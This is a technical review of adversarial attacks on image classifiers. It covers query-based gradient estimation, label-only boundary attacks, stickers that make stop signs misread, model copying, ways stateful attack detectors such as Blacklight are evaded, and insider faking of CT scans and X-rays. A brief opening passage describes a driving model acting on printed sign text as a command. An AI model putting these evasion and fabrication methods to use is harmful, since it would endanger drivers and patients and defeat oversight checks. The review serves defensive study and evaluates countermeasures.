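Maps go out of date, and roadworks add signs that maps don't show, so the car needs a rule for when its map and its sign recognition system disagree. Obeying the more cautious source would defeat most attacks that hide stop signs. However, it would also make the car obey a false 5 km/h limit, which is the goal of an attacker who makes false signs appear. In that case, it would be safer for the car to warn the driver and keep its speed unchanged until it has more evidence.

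To defend against DiffSign, Ma and colleagues recommend detectors that give more weight to text, because an attacker would then have to print "STOP" on the poster, and people would notice. The most effective of three existing tools for finding adversarial patches still let 44% of attacks through and cut the detection of real signs to 4%.

Reading the text on a sign to identify it is different from following a printed command, which was the risk in the earlier experiments. A detector that checks for the word "STOP" on a red octagon uses the word as evidence about the object, whereas DriveLM acted on a sentence as an instruction. Burbano and colleagues argue that a vehicle should judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings and the vehicle's task. Ignoring all unofficial text would be simpler and would have blocked the signs in their study, but the car would then also ignore a road worker's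 handwritten board.

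## Attacks through repeated queries, and defences against them

An attacker who can submit images to the target model and see its outputs can improve an attack step by step, without having to rely on a substitute model. The number of steps depends largely on how much information each output reveals.

Some systems return a score for each class, such as "pneumonia 82%, normal 18%", while others return only the label. Sometimes outsiders see only an action that follows from the label, such as a symbol on a dashboard or a paid insurance claim. An action usually reveals less than the label would, because other things affect it too. A car may display a sign it detected earlier, and an insurer may refuse a claim for reasons unrelated to the image.

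### Measuring a gradient with scores

A white-box attacker computes the gradient from the weights. An attacker who sees scores can measure it instead, by changing one input value at a time and watching the loss:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ, c) − L(x − h·eᵢ, c) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is an image with a one at input i and zeros everywhere else. The attacker can work out the loss because it depends only on the score for the correct label. Each input takes two queries, so one gradient for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, takes about 301,000 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take about six million. According to *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), the first score-based attack worked pixel by pixel in this way, and later attacks needed fewer queries.

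Practical methods change all the inputs at once. The attacker fills an image u with random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, adds a faint copy of it to x, and sees how the loss changes. After many such tries, the attacker computes

ĝ = the average over all tries of [ ( L(x + σu, c) − L(x, c) ) / σ ] · u

where σ sets the strength of the random pattern. Patterns that raised the loss count positively and patterns that lowered it count negatively. For small σ, the part in square brackets is close to g·u, and the average of (g·u)u over all random patterns is g itself. The estimate is therefore right on average, and the attacker can stop after any number of queries and use a rougher version.

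Learning 150,528 numbers this way still takes many queries. In the linear example used for transfer attacks, the attacker needed the right sign for 75% of the inputs to raise the score from −1.5 to zero. If all the weights are about the same size, getting that many signs right takes roughly 68,000 random patterns, at one query each. Measuring half the inputs one by one and guessing the rest would take about 150,000 queries.

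Real attacks need far fewer queries, for two reasons. Neighbouring pixels often affect the loss in similar ways, so attackers can search among smooth or blocky patterns, which have fewer values to estimate. Attackers also don't need most of the gradient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that getting the signs right for the top 20 to 30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above 70%. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of queries needed by NES, a standard random-pattern attack, at about 900 for an undefended classifier of 32-by-32 colour pictures. Measuring a single gradient input by input for the same classifier would take 6,144 queries.

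### Following the boundary with labels

A small change to an image rarely changes its label, so an attacker who sees only labels usually learns nothing from making one. If the image is on the decision boundary, however, a small change can determine which label it gets. Label-only attacks therefore look for the boundary first and then move along it.

An attacker might want a photograph of a harmless mole classified as malignant. HopSkipJumpAttack, one of the standard methods, can start from a photograph of a malignant mole, which already gets that label. The attacker blends the two photographs and repeatedly halves the interval between them to find the blend where the label switches. Ten queries locate this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the photographs. The attacker then tries many small random changes around that point, weights each one +1 if the classifier returns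 "malignant" and −1 if it doesn't, and averages them. The average points roughly straight across the boundary, into the region labelled "malignant". The attacker steps in that direction, then moves back towards the harmless mole until the label is about to switch again. Each round should end closer to the original photograph, and the attack succeeds once the remaining difference is within the perturbation budget.

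This can take tens of thousands of queries, but the number has been falling. Liu and colleagues designed an attack for budgets below 100 queries. It chooses its first pattern from the clean image's mix of coarse and fine detail, without querying the model, and then flips the sign of one block of the pattern at a time to see which version reaches the decision boundary sooner. With a limit of 50 queries, its success rate against ResNet-50 was 32.5 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. They also report good results on a public set of tissue images. The attack aims for any wrong label, which is enough against a medical classifier with only two labels.

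### One pattern for many scans

*Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (Koga and Takemoto, 2021) uses the model's confidence scores to search for a single faint pattern that fools the model when added to any image of a given type. The search starts with no pattern. At each step it adds or subtracts a randomly chosen smooth wave and keeps the change if the model's total confidence in its original labels falls across a whole set of images. To make the model output one chosen label, the search instead keeps changes that raise the total confidence in that label.

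They attacked three network architectures trained on skin photographs, cross-sectional retinal scans and chest X-rays, then tested the patterns on images they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of test images that received the label the attacker wanted. The figures in brackets give the same share for random noise of the same size.

| Label the attacker wants | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
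|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 60.9% (10.4%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) |
| Harmless mole | 63.8% (64.8%) | 76.0% (66.6%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |
| Abnormal vessels under the retina | 92.2% (25.2%) | 93.5% (24.8%) | 97.9% (24.6%) |
| Normal retina | 27.3% (27.2%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 25.1% (26.5%) |
| Pneumonia | 91.8% (45.9%) | 97.6% (42.4%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |
| No pneumonia | 67.1% (54.4%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.4% (51.5%) |

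The attack always succeeded in making healthy images look diseased but mostly failed to hide disease. It would therefore be more useful to a clinic paid per procedure than to an insurer that wants to refuse treatment. The difference probably comes more from this search method than from the classifiers, because white-box patterns from the same laboratory could also produce the healthy labels. Koga and Takemoto attribute it to the limited information in the scores and, for skin images, to a dataset in which most pictures already showed harmless moles.

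The paper doesn't report the total number of queries, but its settings allow up to two million for chest X-rays (5,000 steps, with up to two tries per step on each of 200 images) and ten million for skin photographs (1,000 images). Koga and Takemoto argue that the number matters little because the attacker can reuse the finished pattern on any number of images. Reuse does lower the number of queries per attacked image, but the operator of a service that logs its traffic would still have millions of chances to notice the search.

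### A sticker designed from labels alone

A sticker on a road sign has to work from many distances and angles. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) uses this requirement to get more information from a classifier that returns only labels. The method simulates 100 views of the altered sign, with different angles, lighting and blur, submits them all and counts how many get the wrong label the attacker wants. The attacker can use this count as a score: if a change to the sticker raises it from 60 to 63, the change helped.

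The attack first lays a picture of the sign the attacker wants the classifier to predict over the real sign. It tests small squares of this overlay and removes those that contribute least to the count, until only a few areas remain for stickers. Then it adjusts their colours with the random-pattern estimate, using the count in place of the loss. Each count takes 100 queries, so an estimate from ten random patterns takes about 1,000.

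Feng and colleagues ran GRAPHITE on a research classifier of German signs, with American stop signs added, for all 1,806 combinations of true sign and wrong label. On average, an attack took 126,000 queries, covered 16.6% of the image and produced the chosen label in 77.8% of simulated views. They also printed stickers for two of the attacks, put them on a real stop sign and photographed it from 14 positions in three kinds of light. The classifier returned "30 km/h" in 201 of 210 photographs for one attack and "pedestrians" in 198 of 210 for the other. In a drive-by test, the attacks worked in 97.5% and 82.1% of the frames analysed.

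An attacker who accepts a weaker sticker needs far fewer queries. When the team removed squares in random order instead of ranking them first, the average fell to 62,100 queries and the success rate across views dropped by only 1.4 percentage points. With one simulated view instead of 100, the average fell to 572 queries, but the stickers worked in only 19.9% of views, and for 141 of the 1,806 combinations they worked in none. A sticker that works one time in five might still fool a car that acts on a single reading.

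GRAPHITE's stickers can consist of several separate pieces, so defences that assume a single patch may not stop them. Feng and colleagues tested this digitally on small everyday images by attacking PatchGuard, a defence with provable guarantees against a single patch. The classifier gave their chosen label in an average of 72.5% of simulated views.

These results may not hold as well on a road. Hamon and Junklewitz rebuilt the white-box version of GRAPHITE and came close to its published success rate of 77.5%, but the rate fell to 55.0% when they tested the stickers under a different set of simulated conditions. It fell below 20% when they combined rotation, colour shifts and a change of perspective. In their laboratory, moving the camera slightly could determine whether a printed sticker worked. They didn't test the label-only version, which also tunes its stickers to a fixed set of simulated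 views and might have the same weakness. That version did well in its own field tests, but they covered only two attacks on one sign.

### Copying the model

An attacker can also use queries to copy the target, by submitting images, recording the answers and training a network on them. This network can then serve as the substitute in a transfer attack. Papernot and colleagues made this approach well known in 2017. According to Li and colleagues, the early demonstrations worked on small models that classify handwritten digits, and later work found the method much less effective against larger models or when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label.

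Medical image classifiers are harder to copy in one respect, because attackers can't easily get the millions of images that some copying methods use. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 5,000 queries, each returning only a label. Their main target was a published model that looks for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. They queried it with frames from 64 public ultrasound videos and ignored the diagnoses that came with them.

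Their method, QueryWise, first trains an ordinary copy of the target on the 5,000 answers. The public videos contain about 15,800 frames, so more than 10,000 have no answer. QueryWise then trains a second network on all the frames, using the target's answers where they exist and the first copy's confident predictions elsewhere. A slowly changing average of the second network's earlier versions also supplies predictions, which keeps the network from reproducing the first copy's mistakes too closely.

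The best copy was 77.0% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the original and 71.3% for a copy of the same design trained on the answers alone. The best copy found 90% of the cancers, nearly as many as the original's 92.9%, but gave more false alarms. Raj and colleagues note that two radiologists scored 70.0% and 68.3% on this task. The copy's lead over the radiologists is uncertain, because their scores come from an earlier paper and the models' percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 120 images.

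A transfer attack depends more on how often the copy agrees with the original than on how often the copy is right. The most accurate copy gave the same answer as the original on 77% of test images, and another copy did so on 80%. Raj and colleagues measured this agreement but did not test whether noise computed on a copy would fool the original. A copy that disagrees on one image in five has a noticeably different decision boundary, so the noise would probably have to be stronger than in a white-box attack. A copy could still work better than an unrelated network, and once the attacker has it, they can do all further work without the target's operator seeing it.

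### Who can ask thousands of questions

A cloud diagnostic service offers the most convenient access, since a customer can submit images with a program and get answers in seconds. Feng and colleagues give prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries for general image services. At those rates, QueryWise would cost less than $8, an average GRAPHITE attack less than $200, and Koga and Takemoto's chest X-ray pattern up to $3,000. A diagnostic service would probably charge more and know its customers better, because most would be hospitals with a contract. But thousands of scans from a hospital would not seem unusual.

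An insurer's claims portal answers queries much more slowly. If the insurer runs a classifier on the images attached to claims, each query is a logged claim with a patient's name and a clinician's signature, and a false claim can be fraud even if the attack fails. The answer arrives days later as a payment or a refusal, possibly after a person has also looked at the image. A clinic that files 20 such claims per working day would need 50 working days to make 1,000 queries. If the clinic's attack followed the classifier's decision boundary, most of those claims would contain almost the same image.

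Copying the model suits the portal better, because the queries can be honest claims for different patients. At 20 claims a day, the clinic would collect 5,000 answers in about a year without submitting any altered images. Payment decisions would be noisier than the labels Raj and colleagues had, so the clinic's copy would probably be worse than theirs.

A car gives one reading each time it passes a sign. An average GRAPHITE attack uses 126,000 queries, which would take about 780 hours of driving at 5 mph with 50-metre approaches. It would need roughly 1,260 printed stickers, because the attack tests each version of the sticker 100 times. The 572-query version tests each sticker only once, so it would take three and a half hours of driving and 572 stickers. An attacker could show the patterns on a portable screen instead of printing them, but would still have to do the driving, because the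 speed-limit readers in Wang's tests updated only as the car passed the sign.

GRAPHITE also sent digital pictures directly to the classifier, an advantage that a driver lacks. An attacker might get similar access by removing the camera unit from a car and feeding it pictures on a workbench. The main difficulty would then be reverse engineering the unit rather than driving time, and the result should apply to every car with the same unit and software.

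### Rate limits, hidden scores and noise

A rate limit is easy to add, but its effect depends heavily on how many queries the attack needs. With a limit of 200 images a day, an average GRAPHITE attack would take 630 days and QueryWise 25 days, while a 50-query attack would finish on the first day. Using ten accounts would cut the first two to 63 days and 2.5 days. The limit also has to leave room for honest users, and a busy radiology department could easily need more than 200 images a day. A limit on near-identical images of one patient would affect fewer honest users, but the service would have to recognise those images.

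Hiding the scores forces the attacker to use label-only methods, which usually need more queries. GRAPHITE shows one way to recover some of the missing information. Hiding scores also has a drawback in medicine because, as Koga and Takemoto note, a confidence score helps a clinician decide whether to trust the answer. A product could show rounded scores as a compromise. In the linear example, a random pattern with σ = 0.02 typically changes the disease probability by about 0.12 percentage points, which a display in whole percentages would usually hide. The attacker could respond with stronger patterns, which would need to look harmless only if someone inspected them.

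Adding random noise to the scores works in much the same way. If the noise had a standard deviation of one percentage point, the attacker in this example would need about 75 times as many queries for an equally good estimate. With probes ten times as strong, the attacker would need less than twice as many as without noise. Feng and colleagues mention a subtler defence that alters the scores to lead the attacker's search in the wrong direction, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes such a defence against score-based attackers who adapt.

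Some defences against copying also alter the scores. Raj and colleagues tried three of them, and none consistently made the copies worse. When a copy did lose accuracy, the protected model usually did too. This is expected with an attacker who records only labels, since altering the scores doesn't affect the labels unless the change is large enough to give a different answer.

A service could go further and return random labels to users it suspects of an attack. Feng and colleagues point out that this could give the attacker a wrong label for an unaltered image, which is an adversarial example with no perturbation. In a hospital, clinicians wrongly flagged as attackers would receive random diagnoses for real patients.

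### Detecting similar queries

Most query attacks submit long series of nearly identical images, which honest users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed watching for such series. Their detector was stateful, meaning that it stored each account's earlier queries, whereas ordinary defences check each image separately. It compared every new image with the most similar earlier ones and banned the account if they were too close.

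An attacker can get around a ban by opening another account. Feng and colleagues tested this on a classifier of small everyday pictures. Standard, unmodified attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time when the attacker could switch to a new account after each ban. The fastest attack needed two accounts on average, and the slowest needed 21.

Blacklight, a detector built by Li and colleagues, keeps a single store of image fingerprints for all accounts. To make a fingerprint, it rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short segments and turns each segment into a hash, a code that is always the same for the same content but reveals nothing about it. A selection of these codes forms the fingerprint. Nearly identical images share many codes, so Blacklight rejects a query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. In Li and colleagues' tests, it detected most attacks within two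 to six queries and reduced their success to zero, even when the attacker continued after being detected.

Feng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on GRAPHITE, then attacked Blacklight and three other stateful defences adaptively. An attacker can get some information from every rejection about how similar two queries may be. Their method uses the first rejections to learn this, then makes its queries just different enough to avoid being rejected. The table shows its results against Blacklight on everyday photographs, with a limit of 100,000 queries. The last column is an average over successful attacks.

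| Attack | Answers used | Goal | Ordinary version | Adaptive version | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | Chosen label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | Any wrong label | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Chosen label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | Chosen label | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | Label | Any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | Label | Any wrong label | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

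Blacklight still stopped at least half of the attempts by three of the four label-only attacks, but an attacker can choose the one that works. The extra queries also added little expense, from under $1 to about $18 per adversarial example at the general image services' rates. Comparing NES with HopSkipJump also suggests how much hiding the scores hinders an attacker. Without the scores, an attacker who wanted a particular label needed more than twice as many queries and succeeded half as often.

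Neither stricter settings nor a second detector stopped the attacks. On small images, raising Blacklight's similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adaptive attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight combined with a second detector, the best attack succeeded 95% of the time.

False alarms would probably be more common in medicine and on the road than on those unrelated pictures, because neighbouring slices of a CT scan look alike, as do successive frames from a camera. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and stills from fixed cameras. Blacklight's average false positive rate was 31% on small pictures and 42% on larger ones, mostly because of the stills. When the researchers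 tuned it to avoid false alarms, it found only 54 to 67% of the attack queries. The paper defines the false positive rate in two ways, so these numbers are best used for comparing detectors.

Lee and colleagues add a second check. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's scores for those queries should depend on one another, while its scores for unrelated still images should vary at random. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries and then applies a standard statistical test for this dependence. It detected nearly all the attack queries, with false positive rates of 0% and 6%, and needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on small images and 45 on larger ones. Lee and colleagues report that it also withstood the adaptive method from 2023.

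The result is promising for cloud services, but the second check may not suit every honest use. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the picture and the classifier's score for it should rise steadily, which is the sort of trend the check looks for. An ultrasound video of a beating heart would produce regular swings in the score. The adaptive method from 2023 also predates the second check, so it is a weaker test of the defence than an attack designed to get past both checks.

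Attacks are becoming short enough to finish before a detector has received many queries. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attack's queries. The attack's smallest query budgets are about equal to the number of queries Lee and colleagues' detector needs, but Lee and colleagues didn't test their detector against it.

Copying a classifier poses a different problem for these detectors, because the images need not resemble one another. The video frames that Raj and colleagues submitted might have set off Blacklight, but an honest clinic's ultrasound videos would set it off too. Lee's second check would have little evidence to use, since a copier can choose all 5,000 images before seeing any of the classifier's outputs.

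A detector's effectiveness also depends on who runs it. Feng and colleagues assumed that accounts are easy to create, as they are on many websites, but a hospital contract or a place on an insurer's list of approved clinics is harder to get. Per-account limits should therefore work better in medicine than their results suggest, at least against outsiders. An insurer is in an even better position, because it can compare a new image with every earlier claim and knows who submitted each one. A car manufacturer is in the weakest position, because it can't tell that owners are testing patterns on their own cars unless the cars send back camera recordings.

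## Insiders who can change the image

Some insiders control the image, whether or not they know anything about the model. A clinic that bills an insurer, for example, decides which images to send, though it can't easily send the insurer's classifier thousands of test images. A clinician can alter the images they take or submit. A technician controls what the scanner records, before any file exists. A PACS administrator can open every stored scan, and a company sponsoring a drug trial can alter images after hospitals have sent them in.

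### Four ways to change a scan

| Act | Does it have to fool the classifier? | Does it have to fool a human reader? | What the insider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding adversarial noise | Yes | The reader must not notice the noise, but still sees the true anatomy | The file, and the target model or a substitute |
| Editing the anatomy | Yes, though a convincing lesion usually does this by itself | Yes, if anyone reads the scan | The file, and a program that can add or remove a lesion |
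| Substituting another patient's scan | No, the label is right for the scan it receives | Only about whose body the scan shows | A suitable scan, and a way to file it under the wrong name |
| Fabricating a whole image | Yes, in the same way as an edit | Yes, if anyone reads the scan | An image generator, and a believable file to put the image in |

An insider's choice of attack depends largely on whether a person also reads the scan. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a radiologist may easily catch adversarial noise, because the software then reports something the picture doesn't show. They also expect radiologists to catch a completely different image, since it won't match the patient's history and earlier scans. Editing a small part of the right patient's scan avoids both problems. But adversarial noise is enough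 if the scan is only processed by an insurer's software.

### Lung tumours that radiologists believed

CT-GAN, which Mirsky and colleagues built to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, edits the anatomy shown in the scan. It cuts out a small cube and blanks the middle, and a neural network fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. The network used to add cancers was trained on tumours and always fills the gap with one, while a second network, used to remove cancers, was trained on tiny harmless nodules. The program then adds noise like the scanner's own and pastes the cube back. Adding four tumours this way changes well under 1% of the scan. The process needs no human help, so it could run inside a hospital network that has no internet connection.

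Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that Mirsky's team had altered 60 of them. They found cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and called 94% of those with removed tumours healthy, according to the paper's summary, though its results table gives 90% (81 of 90 readings) for the removals. They made almost no mistakes on unaltered scans. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. One radiologist noticed some noise where a tumour had been, but nobody reported anything else odd.

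The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones. (The paper also gives 70% and 90%, which include the screening software as a fourth reader.) These percentages come from only five patients of each kind, but the difference makes sense because a radiologist who expects tampering can examine a strange tumour closely but has little to examine where one was removed.

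Cruder edits, in which the team pasted ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans, didn't work. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong image grain. In 2019, avoiding such flaws required a purpose-built network that took 26 hours to train.

### Altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues made similar edits to mammograms and tested software and people separately. They built a classifier with images from 1,284 women, then trained networks to add cancer to healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. The edits changed the classifier's answer on 69.1% of the test images it had originally classified correctly. Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, but adding it worked on only 209 of 319. Removal was probably easier because the classifier already tended to label images healthy, having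 found only 44 of the 74 real cancers before the edits.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether mammograms were real or altered, without diagnosing them. Next they studied 100 real images, each shown beside its altered version and a third image of the differences, and judged a new set. The table gives the share of images they labelled correctly.

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes, before training | Fakes, after | Real images, before | Real images, after |
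|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On average, the training barely helped. Readers caught 49% of the fakes, up from 46%, but accepted only 78% of the real images, down from 83%. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also began rejecting about half of the real mammograms. Only reader 3 clearly improved. Zhou and colleagues think a better course could do more, and that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms in exchange for catching more fakes. The number of false alarms would depend on how rare fakes are.

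### X-rays from a chatbot

By 2026, an insider no longer had to train a model to make fake X-rays. Tordjman and colleagues made them with ChatGPT for a study published in *Radiology* that March. Seventeen radiologists from six countries saw 264 X-rays, half of them fake, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026).

The 17 radiologists first assessed the quality of 154 images and gave diagnoses, without knowing the purpose of the study. ChatGPT had made 77 of the images, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. When the researchers asked whether anything looked unusual, seven radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images, though this doesn't measure how many of the fakes they caught. The other ten had each looked at 77 fakes without reporting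 any. Some of this was probably due to unfamiliarity, which will pass. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the radiologists hadn't known ChatGPT could make such X-rays.

After a warning, the radiologists told real X-rays from fake ones with 75% accuracy on average, with individual scores ranging from 58% to 92%. On another 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by an open-source research generator called RoentGen, their average accuracy was 70%. Years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and muscles did better. *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, an article in the urgent-care journal JUCM, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images.

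Four AI models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task with the ChatGPT images. GPT-4o, which had made those images, did best, but its accuracy fell to 75.5% on RoentGen's images (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*). A model that detects one generator's fakes well may therefore do less well on another's.

Newer generators make fakes that are harder to recognise, especially when they edit a real X-ray. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, gave two commercial generators the findings from real radiology reports, either alone or with a healthy person's X-ray to edit. Four radiologists flagged as fake 56% of the images generated from findings alone, 34% of the edited X-rays and 7.6% of the genuine ones.

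Four out of five images in that test were synthetic. Suppose instead that one X-ray in 1,000 at a hospital is an edited fake. At the same rates, the radiologists would flag 34 fakes and about 7,600 genuine images out of every 100,000, so staff would have to investigate about 225 flagged images to find one fake. The flags would be more useful to an insurer looking into a suspect clinic. If a fifth of the clinic's images were edited fakes, slightly more than half of the flagged images would be fake.

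### Does an insider still need adversarial noise?

An insider who can replace an image seems to have no need to compute adversarial noise for it. A dermatologist who wants a "malignant" result could submit a photo of another patient's melanoma. The classifier would correctly label the photo malignant, and so would any doctor who checked it.

Finlayson and colleagues replied to this objection in their 2018 paper. They wrote that retinas, chest X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and detect that it shows someone else. It could also search all earlier claims and expose a fraudster who kept reusing images of the same few patients. Neither check would catch adversarial noise, because the noise can leave intact the features that identify the patient.

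Later work supports the claim about chest X-rays. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* (2022), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues trained a network to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same person, and it was right 95.55% of the time. That is accurate enough to flag images for review, but not to reject claims automatically. If its errors fell evenly on matching and non-matching pairs, 1,000 honest comparisons would produce about 45 false alarms.

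The claim about skin is weaker. The study Finlayson's team cited looked at skin around the eyes, and a close-up of a mole may not contain enough detail to identify anyone. A dermatologist could also photograph a different mole on the same patient, and the identity check would correctly find a match.

These checks also help only if hospitals run them. Ueda and Morishita (2023), in *Patient Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning for Preventing Human Errors*, wanted to use image matching to catch X-rays filed under the wrong name, and wrote that no such method had entered clinical use. Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida (2024) wrote in *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* that radiologists usually rely on the name in the file and find it hard to notice when the name is wrong. A simple swap could therefore still go unnoticed in many hospitals.

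Adversarial noise is no longer the only way to alter an image and still pass a check that it belongs to the right patient. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research tool that adds a disease to a person's chest X-ray and keeps most of the other anatomy. Two readers with radiology training found 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested disease appeared in 89 to 99% of images. However, the tool often added an enlarged heart that nobody had requested.

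The edited X-rays were closer to the originals than real follow-up X-rays of the same people were by one measure of similarity, and less close by another. Cooke's team didn't test the edits on an identity matcher, but a matcher would probably accept many of them, because it has to accept the changes that illness and a new visit cause in real X-rays. A fully fabricated X-ray shows nobody's chest, so it would pass a search for reused images but should fail a comparison with the patient's earlier X-rays, if there are any.

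Noise still has an advantage over editing when someone may examine the image later. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a trial sponsor that uses noise to shift the software's tumour measurements and then publicly releases the scans, which look normal. Noise also lets a clinic blame the software if the next scan shows no cancer, whereas a clinic that edited the scan would have to explain why the tumour vanished. Even so, editing is probably now the better choice for most insiders whose images a doctor might check.

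### Signing the scan at the scanner

Hospitals can check whether a file has changed since it left the scanner, so they don't have to recognise fakes. Levy and colleagues explain how digital signatures do this. The scanner computes a hash of the whole image, which changes if any pixel does, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The radiologist's workstation or the classifier computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with the scanner's public key. The perturbation budget then doesn't matter, because changing one pixel by 1/255 invalidates the signature just as adding a tumour would.

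Finlayson and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the scanner immediately stores a hash of each image for later reference. The hash has to be stored where the insider can't reach it, because a PACS administrator who can overwrite both the scan and its hash can compute a new one. Forging a signature, however, takes the scanner's secret key. Either method would also help against a ransom attack that Mirsky and colleagues describe, in which the attacker alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones, because the hospital could find the altered scans itself.

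The DICOM format already supports signatures, and Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, list them among the building blocks of a secure PACS. There are no good figures on how many hospitals use them, but the evidence suggests that very few do. Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that some PACS vendors offered signatures but that they had never seen the feature in use. In 2022, Levy and colleagues noted that some scanners could create signatures. In 2026, RSNA was still relaying a recommendation that scanners attach them automatically and link them to the technologist who took the image.

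One obstacle is that somebody has to issue, distribute and withdraw the keys. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributes the slow start to the lack of a system for doing this. Old equipment is probably another obstacle, since it holds back even encryption, a more basic measure. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky's team entered the CT room at night after cleaners had opened the doors, and in 30 seconds hid a small computer on the cable between the scanner and the PACS. A test scan of a medical dummy crossed the network in readable form. The PACS supplier, with more than 2,000 installations, told the team that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because encryption was not common practice.

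Digital signatures would stop an intruder who alters an image after the scanner signs it, but not the technician or clinician who takes the image. If a technician scans the wrong person under the patient's name, the scanner signs the result and every later signature check succeeds. The same checks succeed if an eye doctor puts an adversarial pattern on the camera lens, because the pattern is in the image before the camera signs it. Signatures also don't help if the workstation doesn't verify them or accepts unsigned files, because an insider can then alter the image and delete its signature.

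A trial sponsor doesn't have the hospitals' signing keys, so signatures should work well against it. But hospitals remove patients' names before they send images to a trial, which breaks a signature over the whole file. DICOM allows a signature over only part of the file, such as the pixels. That signature would survive the removal of names, but it would not tie the scan to a patient, so the sponsor could swap one patient's signed scan for another's. To prevent this, the scanner would have to sign the pixels together with the patient's code number in the trial.

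### Logs, earlier scans and second opinions

Access logs record who opened or replaced a file, which should deter a clinician who works under their own name. They don't stop an administrator who can rewrite them, and an intruder who uses a stolen password is logged under the password owner's name. Passwords may be easy to steal. Mirsky's hidden computer collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members within ten minutes.

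Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier scans works against swaps and fabrications, unless the patient has no earlier scans or the attacker is an administrator who can alter those too. Even a careful comparison might fail, because Mirsky and colleagues found that they could make a false tumour grow from one scan to the next. If an insider edits an old X-ray and submits it as new, too close a match with the original should also raise suspicion, because two real X-rays of one person never line up exactly.

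Placing images side by side helps people too. Wang and colleagues showed their chest radiologists each edited X-ray they had missed next to a real X-ray with the same disease, and asked which was fake. The radiologists chose correctly 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary work, however, a radiologist wouldn't know that one of the two was fake.

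An independent second reading is a good defence against noise on clear-cut images. It fails on borderline images, where an honest second reader might agree with either label. It also fails against a convincing edit, because both readers see the same false tumour. Finlayson and colleagues also propose that an outside organisation process the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer can alter them on the way. This guards against everyone except the people who operate the camera or scanner, but in a small clinic the doctor who profits from the diagnosis may be one of them.

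Watermarks are signals hidden in an image. A scanner could add one that identifies the hospital or technician, and tampering with the image would damage it. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one, perhaps because a watermark adds noise to the scan. An image generator could also use a watermark to mark everything it makes as artificial. Blum mentions both kinds. A generator's watermark would catch a careless claimant who uses ChatGPT, but not one who runs an open-source generator and removes the step that adds the mark.

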